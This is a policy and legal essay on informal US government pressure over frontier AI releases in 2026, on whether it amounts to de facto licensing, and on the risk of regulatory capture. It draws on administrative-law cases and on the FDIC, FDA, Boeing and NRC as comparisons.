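Lars Noah, a law professor at the University of Florida, described "administrative arm-twisting" in *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997). He defined it as an agency's threat to impose a penalty or withhold a benefit in the hope that a company will "voluntarily" do something the agency could not order directly. Companies rarely sue, so judges seldom consider whether the agency had the power it was using.

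Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people in agencies, industry and advocacy groups for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) to learn why companies follow official advice that does not legally bind them. One important reason was that they needed the agency's approval for their products or plans. Another was that they would deal with the same officials for years and wanted to stay on good terms. Both reasons would apply to an AI developer that had to license a new model every few months.

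Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defends agencies' use of threats instead of formal rules in *Agency Threats* (2011). When an industry is new and changing quickly, an agency that writes a formal rule may get it wrong and then find it hard to change. A warning influences companies at once and lets the agency learn before it commits to a rule. Wu's defence is strongest when uncertainty is high, as it is with frontier AI. It is less convincing when the threat is secret, because nobody outside the company can point out the agency's mistakes.

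### Cable mergers, crypto and farm antibiotics

Companies that merge need the FCC's approval to transfer their broadcasting and communications licences. The FCC considers whether the deal serves the public interest. If it is not satisfied, it can order a hearing, which usually ends the deal.

In April 2010, a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had not shown it had authority to stop Comcast, a cable company, from slowing down some customers' internet traffic. Nine months later, Comcast needed the FCC's approval to take control of the broadcaster NBCUniversal. As a condition of approval, Comcast committed to follow the agency's new net neutrality rules for seven years, even if a court struck them down. Comcast did not challenge the condition. A court struck down most of the rules in 2014, but Comcast remained bound by them until 2018.

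Customers of another cable company, Charter, did challenge merger conditions. When the FCC approved Charter's purchase of two rivals in 2016, it barred Charter from charging online video services for connections to its network and required it to offer discounted internet access to poorer households. Several customers argued that these conditions raised their bills. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit ruled that they could sue over both conditions and struck both down. But by then the FCC had new leaders, who did not defend them on the merits, so the court never had to decide how far the FCC's power over mergers goes.

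The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, worked more privately. Between March 2022 and May 2023 it wrote to banks offering or planning services linked to cryptocurrency. In one letter it said, "We respectfully ask that you pause all crypto asset-related activity." The FDIC examines these banks, rates them and can start proceedings to end their insurance, so a bank would find it hard to refuse. Banks generally may not publish their correspondence with supervisors.

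In October 2023, the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had not told the banks how long its review would take or what would end it. The public saw the letters only after Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, backed a freedom of information lawsuit. That case was about access to documents, and no court ruled on whether the FDIC could have ordered the pause. Travis Hill, who became the agency's acting head in January 2025, said that most of the banks had stopped trying. The collapse of several large crypto companies in 2022 gave the FDIC a serious reason for caution, but it does not explain why the agency set no deadline.

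The FDA provides a better example for Wu. Farmers used to give healthy animals antibiotics to make them grow faster, which makes bacteria more likely to become resistant. In 1977 the agency proposed withdrawing its approval for some of these uses, but it never held the hearings the law requires. In December 2013, it asked manufacturers, in published guidance, to remove growth promotion from their labels within three years and to put the remaining uses under a vet's supervision. All 26 manufacturers agreed. The FDA could have tried to withdraw approval for each drug, and the companies would also need it to approve their future products.

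No manufacturer asked a court to rule on the request. Environmental and consumer groups had sued earlier to make the FDA use its formal powers, and in 2012 a judge ordered it to hold the hearings. An appeals court reversed that order two to one in 2014, which left the FDA free to rely on cooperation. Sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals fell by a third between 2016 and 2017, according to the FDA's annual report. Unlike the FDIC, the FDA had made its request publicly, taken comments on a draft and set a deadline.

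### How the June order came about

Federal review of AI models before release began with agreements. Early in 2026, the Commerce Department announced that several leading laboratories would let CAISI, its AI testing unit, examine models in advance. The White House then drafted an executive order to extend the arrangement and invited company leaders to watch President Trump sign it on May 21.

The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026), David Sacks had telephoned the President that morning. He reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become de facto licensing, in which companies wait for government consent although no law openly requires it. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought dropping the order would make this problem worse. Officials would still want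 access to powerful models, and without an agreed process they would get it through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

Trump signed a revised version on June 2. The main change was that the review period fell from 90 days to 30. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives officials 60 days to set up two things:

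- A classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

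The 30 days run before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, not before the public release. If the partners then need a month to test their own systems, the public could wait two months.

Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. An agency therefore cannot cite the framework as its legal authority for licensing, but the disclaimer does not forbid licensing under another law, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require an export licence for Anthropic's models. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue an official for treating the voluntary framework as compulsory.

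### GPT-5.6 waits 13 days

OpenAI was preparing its next model, GPT-5.6, when the export order took Anthropic's models off the market. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 24, Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

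OpenAI launched the limited preview on June 26. According to Quartz (2026), the company planned to start with 20 partners, and Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The company argued that the restriction kept its best tools from people who defend computer networks, among others.

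CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the company had a green light, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that the company itself said it had a green light from government leaders. Altman did not say what the "many changes" were. He supported government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

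The White House denied that it had cleared anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published July 8, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

### A framework that only companies have read

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order made the capability tests classified but not the framework. An official explained in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the administration did not intend to share every unclassified document with the public.

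Officials went through the document with companies at the White House on August 4. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement.

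Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed on them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026), the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Several officials, rather than a single agency, would conduct the review together.

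A developer normally uses its newest model for its own research before releasing it. If the limit on employees applies to the developer's own staff, as Nolan reads it, taking part delays the company's next model as well as its current one. A company that ignored the framework would avoid that delay, so the companies' agreement suggests that they expect either to benefit from the review or to face trouble if they refuse.

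In a September 9 letter, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Under Wu's theory, an agency issues warnings while it is still learning, and outsiders can help it learn. Because the framework is unpublished, only the companies under review can tell officials where its tests or definitions are wrong.

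### The September accord

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. The accord is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The two-page document sets out four layers of control that developers of frontier models should adopt (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor its models during training and use, including for the risk that they break into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works. Independent board members should oversee all of this and make sure any problems get fixed.

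The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The accord is the least like a licence of the 2026 measures, because none of the four layers requires a company to wait for an official.

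### Is this de facto licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case for the label. It argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that together the steps do. In its account, the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and the export order against Anthropic serves as an implicit threat to every other developer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also speaks of a "de facto licensing regime" in Nolan's report.

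The table applies the label to each of the three arrangements that officials call voluntary.

| | GPT-5.6 preview | August framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government asked for | A launch limited to approved partners | Up to 30 days of access before release to partners | Internal controls and outside audits |
| Who chooses the early users | The government reportedly approved each customer | The developer and officials together | The developer |
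| Known penalty for refusing | None | None | None |
| Did a developer wait for consent? | Yes, for 13 days | Not publicly known | No consent to wait for |

The GPT-5.6 release fits the label "de facto licensing". OpenAI had planned an open launch and said it did not like the alternative, but it released the model widely only after officials were satisfied. The licensing was de facto because, as the White House correctly says, no law required OpenAI to wait.

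It is less clear that fear of an export order made OpenAI agree. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that the company had promised to comply with the June order a week before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. A source also told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 before then. There is no public record of anyone threatening the company. But promising to share a model for testing is a much smaller concession than letting the government approve customers one by one, and OpenAI made the larger concession only after Anthropic's models had become unavailable. The Information reported that Altman told staff a limited preview was the best path to releasing the model widely as soon as possible. He would have little reason to say this if OpenAI could safely have released it widely at once.

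The threat could work without anyone stating it, as some rough arithmetic shows. OpenAI lost 13 days of full sales by waiting. If refusing had risked an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's, and lost time were all that mattered, waiting would have made sense only if the chance of a shutdown was above 13/18, or about 72%. But nobody knew in late June how long Anthropic's models would stay offline. If OpenAI feared a 90-day shutdown, a chance of about 14% would have been enough. A shutdown would also have cut off customers who had already started to rely on the model. A government can therefore get consent with quite a small risk of a penalty if companies have to guess how severe it would be.

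It is too early to apply the label to the August framework. The decisive evidence would be whether a developer suffered for declining the review or for releasing a model against officials' wishes. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber, but this does not show that Google waited for permission to release it.

Other critics think the government has too little power over releases. An essay in Just Security praises the classified benchmark as a foundation for reviewing models but argues that the administration undermined it by refusing to make the review binding. Both this complaint and the one about de facto licensing can be true, because officials can put heavy pressure on the companies they call, while companies they overlook have no duty to tell them anything. Bailey (2026) objects in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*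 that such deal-by-deal policy has no clear standard or predictable process.

### A request is rarely a final action

A developer that wanted to challenge a request under the APA would first have to show that it was a final agency action. The test comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The Fish and Wildlife Service had advised another federal agency to keep minimum water levels in two reservoirs to protect endangered fish, and ranchers who used the water sued. Nobody disputed that the Service had finished deciding, so the question was whether its decision had legal consequences. The advice was officially only an opinion, but the ranchers could sue because the other agency's staff could face civil and criminal penalties if the agency ignored the Service's conditions and harmed the fish.

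*Bennett* helps a company that can point to a similar legal consequence, but practical pressure is usually not enough. In *Holistic Candlers v. FDA* (2012), the agency had sent letters warning makers of ear candles, which people burn in their ears as a home remedy, that they were selling unapproved medical devices and might face seizures or injunctions. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the letters were not final because they imposed no obligations and did not commit the FDA to acting.

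If OpenAI had sued, it would have had a harder case than the candle makers. The White House had asked for a staggered launch while testing continued, and had named no law that OpenAI would break by refusing. The APA also does not cover the President, so a court might have had to decide whether it covers the White House offices that made the request. Judge Lin treated Hegseth's post about Anthropic as a final action, but Hegseth had announced a ban with immediate effect, which officials who call their requests voluntary avoid doing.

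If a developer refused the request and the Commerce Department responded with an export order, that order would have legal consequences. Courts still could not apply arbitrary-and-capricious review to the request, because it was not final, or to the order, because export controls are exempt from such review.

### Can the customers sue?

Customers may be more willing to sue than a developer that wants to stay on good terms with officials, but they would have to show standing under *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). In that case, two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had repeatedly urged platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had often started before officials contacted them, so the users could not show that the government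 had caused particular removals. They also could not show that officials would probably cause more removals in the near future, which they needed for an injunction.

A customer left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have had better evidence of causation, because OpenAI publicly said that it had limited the launch at the government's request and would have preferred a different approach. But a court could hardly have ruled in the 13 days before the public release, and after that the customer would have had to show that officials were likely to hold back another model it needed. If the next developer said that it preferred a slow launch for its own safety reasons, a customer's claim would look much more like *Murthy*.

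The Charter customers succeeded because the FCC had written its conditions into an order. The court could see what the government required and knew that striking down the conditions would free the company to act differently. When the pressure comes in a phone call between a cabinet secretary and a chief executive, a judge has much less evidence on either point.

### When pressure becomes censorship

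The First Amendment can prohibit informal government pressure even without final agency action. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The commission had no power to ban a book, and the state argued that distributors were free to ignore it. The Supreme Court found that, in practice, distributors had stopped selling the books out of fear, and ruled that the system was an unlawful prior restraint.

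The Court unanimously reaffirmed that approach in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that supervises insurers and other financial companies. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that she had privately offered to be lenient about unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held that, if the allegation was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment by using her power over insurers to punish the NRA's speech. Courts distinguish coercion from persuasion by considering the official's power over the company, the wording and tone of the message, whether the company took it as a threat, and whether the official mentioned harmful consequences.

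On those factors, a developer could reasonably argue that a request from Lutnick was coercive, since he had shut down a rival's models two weeks earlier. But *Vullo* forbids coercion that aims to punish or suppress speech. Officials who asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 gave cybersecurity as their reason, and there is no evidence that they wanted to change what the model said about politics. A court would also have to accept that releasing a model involves speech. *Vullo* would help a developer far more if officials privately made a model's release depend on its political answers, which the Center for American Progress thinks is easy to imagine.

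Winning in court may not bring damages either. In 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted in 2018. An official who did the same today would find it harder to claim that the law was unclear.

Congress could close much of this gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a developer could challenge a restriction imposed outside the emergency procedure in court without proving that the action was final under *Bennett*, although it would still have to be willing to sue.

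### Do strict courts drive agencies underground?

If courts make formal rules slow and risky to issue, agencies may rely more on requests and threats. Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) that strict judicial review and other procedural burdens were pushing agencies towards less formal methods.

The best-known case study is *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst. Congress created a federal agency in the 1960s to write safety standards for new cars. After losing in court in the 1970s, the agency wrote fewer ambitious standards and turned to recalling cars with defects, which judges readily upheld. A recall is still a formal decision that a manufacturer can contest, so the case is evidence that agencies shift to the actions courts are least likely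 to overturn, not that they stop making formal decisions.

Broader studies give the theory less support. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Jason and Susan Yackee, 2012) examined Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 and found that the department kept issuing large numbers of them, mostly without long delays. *Strategic or Sincere?* (Connor Raso, 2010) examined published guidance documents and found little sign that agencies often used them to avoid making rules. Neither study could count telephone calls or private letters, which an agency would use if it wanted to leave no trace. Counts of court decisions since *Loper Bright* also leave out these contacts.

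The evidence from the AI case is mixed. An article in Just Security argues that courts would immediately have stopped the administration from creating a permit system without a statute. The threat of judicial review may therefore have helped to make the June order voluntary. But according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's account, the President dropped the first draft because he disliked regulation and feared falling behind China, not because lawyers warned him about the courts.

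Export control law is a better comparison because it is exempt from the APA, so courts demand very little there. Officials still used informal pressure in this field, which suggests that strict review is not the main reason for it. They first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause its release, then sent a private letter, and lifted the controls in return for promises about future models. Two weeks after that letter, OpenAI limited its launch without receiving any order. Informal pressure was faster than a rule, and officials did not have to explain themselves to the public. An AI commission would have the same reasons to use it even if Congress protected its formal decisions from the courts.

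## Check for regulatory capture

Officials won concessions from AI companies in private meetings in the summer of 2026. Companies can use the same meetings to influence officials, and over time a licensing agency may come to protect the businesses it oversees. People allege this regulatory capture far more often than they prove it, partly because almost any decision benefits some company.

### A definition that can be wrong

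Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both Harvard professors, ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Say what policy would serve the public, clearly enough for someone else to show that the claim is mistaken.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that companies intended the shift and did enough to cause a good part of it.

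The first step is the hardest, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket measuring it by the statutes Congress has passed. If Congress told an AI commission to refuse any model with a substantial chance of causing mass casualties, and the commission repeatedly approved models despite alarming test results, that would count as a shift away from the public interest.

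The third step rules out treating what a company expects or wants from an agency as proof of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' point of view and protect them from harsher laws. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction. Similarly, Sam Altman's request for a licensing agency in 2023 shows that OpenAI saw some advantage in one, or thought it right, but not that an agency would serve OpenAI.

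Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the scheme or replace it. They add that companies can capture an agency to loosen its rules as well as to keep out competitors, and call the loosening "corrosive capture".

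### Why a few companies can outweigh everyone else

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Suppose a licensing rule is worth $100 million a year to each of three AI developers and costs 100 million users $3 a year each. With that much at stake, each developer will pay for lawyers, lobbyists and studies. Hardly any user will write a letter to save $3. Officials therefore hear mostly from the developers, even though users lose as much in total as the developers gain.

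Stigler expected industries to use this advantage mainly to keep out competitors. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter say this account fits modern government less well, partly because fewer agencies now regulate a single industry. A frontier AI commission would regulate a single industry, as more agencies once did, and would deal with perhaps half a dozen large companies.

Those companies could influence the commission through four main channels. The commission might depend on their expertise, its staff might hope to work for them, its rules might cost more than smaller rivals could afford, and its leaders might meet them in private. Older licensing systems provide evidence on the first three.

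### Boeing and the problem of expertise

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate safety checks to qualified employees of aircraft manufacturers. These employees act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. It approved the plane in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new flight control software, called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

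The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote, blamed regulatory capture. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure". FAA managers had also overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for another plane. In a later survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56% said outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, investigated separately and found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

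This evidence goes a long way towards meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. Congress had told the FAA to put safety first, managers departed from their experts' advice, and Boeing tried to influence the outcome. But the MCAS failure was due at least as much to the FAA's ignorance as to any capture. The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) reported in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The House investigators found that Boeing had in several cases tried to keep critical information from regulators. An agency misled in this way may fail to protect the public even if it wants to.

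The capture was probably weak rather than strong. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so few people would argue that travellers would have been better off without aircraft certification. The inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, so an audit that checked only for compliance would have missed the problem.

An AI commission would be at a similar disadvantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, gaps in officials' knowledge and concentrated resources make AI especially prone to capture, because lawmakers who recognise their ignorance turn to the dominant companies for advice. The government already turns to them to some extent. After the June export order, Anthropic promised, among other things, to supply staff and computing power for joint research.

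Taking the work back from the company is slow. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX planes in 2019 and restored that power in July 2026, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. A panel blew out of a new MAX in flight in January 2024, and an inspector general's audit that year found FAA oversight of Boeing's production lines "not effective", according to Flying's *DOT Audit*. In August 2026 the FAA approved the design of a smaller version, the MAX-7, after almost a decade of review in which its own staff carried out or directly checked much of the safety-critical work (FAA, 2026). A developer would have replaced a frontier model many times in that period.

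### Reviewers who leave for industry

In *Future Jobs of US Food and Drug Administration's Hematology-Oncology Medical Reviewers* (2016), Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. That is a high proportion, but it does not show that anyone approved a drug to please a future employer. Companies may also want to hire strict reviewers, who know how to get an application through.

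Stronger evidence comes from *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), in which Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann compared patent examiners' decisions with their later careers. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other likely employers. The effect was strongest when those firms were hiring, and the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. An AI commission would be more exposed to capture than the patent office, because its evaluators would have rare skills and only a few possible employers, all of which would be applicants.

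Studies of approval times are harder to interpret. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return has agreed to meet review deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed some of the data behind that finding. Patients had wanted faster reviews as well as the industry, so the bunching may reflect a bad side effect of a popular policy rather than capture. A firm deadline helps an AI licensing law survive a First Amendment challenge, but it may likewise push evaluators to approve a model before they have finished testing it.

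### Nuclear power and excessive caution

Critics of licensing often cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for the opposite failing, being too strict with industry. In 2012 it approved construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. The company says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing the application.

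The NRC's incentives help explain its caution. The public will blame it for an accident, but few people will notice if a safe reactor is never built. It also charges applicants for the hours its staff spend on reviews, so a long review costs the applicant more than the agency. In 2024 Congress told the commission to change its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

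The NRC caused only part of the decline. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and construction costs rose sharply. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of reactor containment buildings.

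The NRC has also been lenient towards existing plants. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down early for an inspection, but the agency let it run for several more weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. An agency can therefore be both slow with newcomers and lenient with incumbents. That combination would benefit established AI developers, even if the slowness came from excessive caution rather than lobbying.

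### Is American AI policy already captured?

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who follow AI policy closely. These were congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. Wei, Ezell and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

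Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured US AI policy, though many worried about how much influence industry had. Their main fear was that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that AI companies had not yet turned their products into successful businesses and so were not trying to protect them. The other thought that legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason is now out of date. The second still has some force, but a smaller company that raised the money for training could lose it all while waiting for a licence.

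The interviewees thought that companies relied more on shaping the discussion than on money:

| Method of influence | Interviews that identified it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by defining which risks matter | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
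| Donations and gifts | 4 |

One former congressional staff member suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would then have little to change, while their competitors would have to catch up. These are informed opinions from a small group, at a time when there were hardly any AI rules to capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a much darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describing the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

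AI lobbying has grown. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. These sums are small for such a company, and they show that it is trying to influence policy but not whether it has succeeded.

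Staff have moved between government and the AI industry in both directions. A former top aide to Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science policy office that helped delay GPT-5.6, was previously a managing director at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether such moves mattered yet. One predicted the moves could become as common as in the defence industry once a company's survival depended on how an agency interpreted a single line of law.

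Companies and their allies also make accusations of regulatory capture in order to oppose regulation. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this tactic. David Sacks used the phrase "regulatory capture" about Dario Amodei's plan for frontier AI. Even if he was right about Anthropic's motives, he still had to show that the plan was worse for the public than the alternatives.

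### Who saw the August framework

The best recent evidence on private access is the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models before release. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the August briefing. In September, a coalition led partly by ARI called for the framework's publication. Its members, which ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Another group, Protect Democracy, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to see the framework and the government's legal basis for it.

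The complaint needs some qualification, because some smaller companies attended the briefing, as did Nvidia, which publishes open models. It is also unclear whom the framework favours. It leaves out open models, so their developers avoid the review, which could help them catch up. But Nolan reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. According to Semafor, companies that missed the briefing may also not volunteer for review because they know too little about it.

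The evidence of capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Large developers had better access and commented on a draft, but outsiders cannot compare that draft with the final text to see whether the comments weakened it. There is also no public evidence that the companies asked officials to exclude anyone. Publishing both versions would settle much of the question.

### Political favouritism

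Regulatory capture, in which companies steer an agency's officials, differs from political favouritism, in which a politician uses the agency to reward friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who blocks one company's model and clears a rival's, perhaps a rival in which the president's family has invested. It also imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election.

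The two can look alike from outside. In March 2026 the White House proposed a law to override state AI rules. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called it "payback" to technology companies that had supported the president's ballroom and funded a film by the First Lady, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. If he is right, the companies bought a policy that helped their whole industry, which is close to capture. In the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, by contrast, Judge Lin found that the government had punished one company for its criticism, which can be explained without industry influence.

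Capture and favouritism need different remedies, which may conflict. An agency can resist capture by hiring its own experts, limiting staff moves between the agency and industry, and hearing from people outside the industry. The Center for American Progress recommends countering favouritism with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to override a restriction. Freeing an agency from political control would also make favouritism harder, but Carpenter and Moss observe that corrosive capture often occurs when a regulator has become more independent of the legislature. A president who can dismiss the head of an agency can remove one who is too close to industry, but also one who has refused to do the president a favour.

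Other interest groups could also try to steer the agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and many other professionals. They might press a central regulator to refuse models that compete with them, and call the refusal a safety measure. A statute listing the harms that justify a refusal would make this harder.

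### Would less discretion prevent capture?

One traditional answer to capture is to give officials fewer choices, because a lobbyist cannot win an exemption from an official who has no power to grant one. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, quotes a report on the FDA by associates of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader: "when the law allows administrative discretion, industry, not the consumer, benefits."

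But companies can also lobby the people who write the statute, and a weak rule that officials cannot change may suit them even better. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said companies had tried to raise the computing thresholds in the European Union's AI Act so that it would cover fewer models. The FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering its threshold could also help developers, whatever its sponsors intended. Discretion is most dangerous when officials can use it privately and without giving reasons.

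In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell, one of the researchers behind the interview study, see several problems with copying the FDA. A drug is a definite substance, but a developer can keep changing an AI model, and other companies can build on it. Nobody can yet put reliable probabilities on some of the worst harms. Some of those harms could also spread from one system to others, or arise before a company applies to release anything. They recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests first.

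Their objections also bear on capture. If an agency has no agreed tests, it will probably borrow the developers' own, and companies will help to decide what counts as safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval regulation, but it too recommends that the government make several preparations before applying such regulation to frontier models. But waiting also carries a risk. Several of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that companies' voluntary safety policies were already setting the agenda for later laws. The safest use of a delay would be to train government evaluators who can design and run tests without the developers' help.

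### What an observer could count

Outsiders can rarely prove intent, but they can look for patterns that deserve an explanation. Four such patterns are fairly easy to measure if the agency publishes its decisions.

| Sign | What to count | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by company size | Refused and withdrawn applications, for large and small developers | Large developers have better safeguards or prepare better applications |
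| Time to decision | Days from first submission to final answer, including time before the agency calls an application complete | New designs take longer to test |
| Unpublished conditions | Licences with terms that only the company and the agency know | A condition would reveal how to misuse the model |
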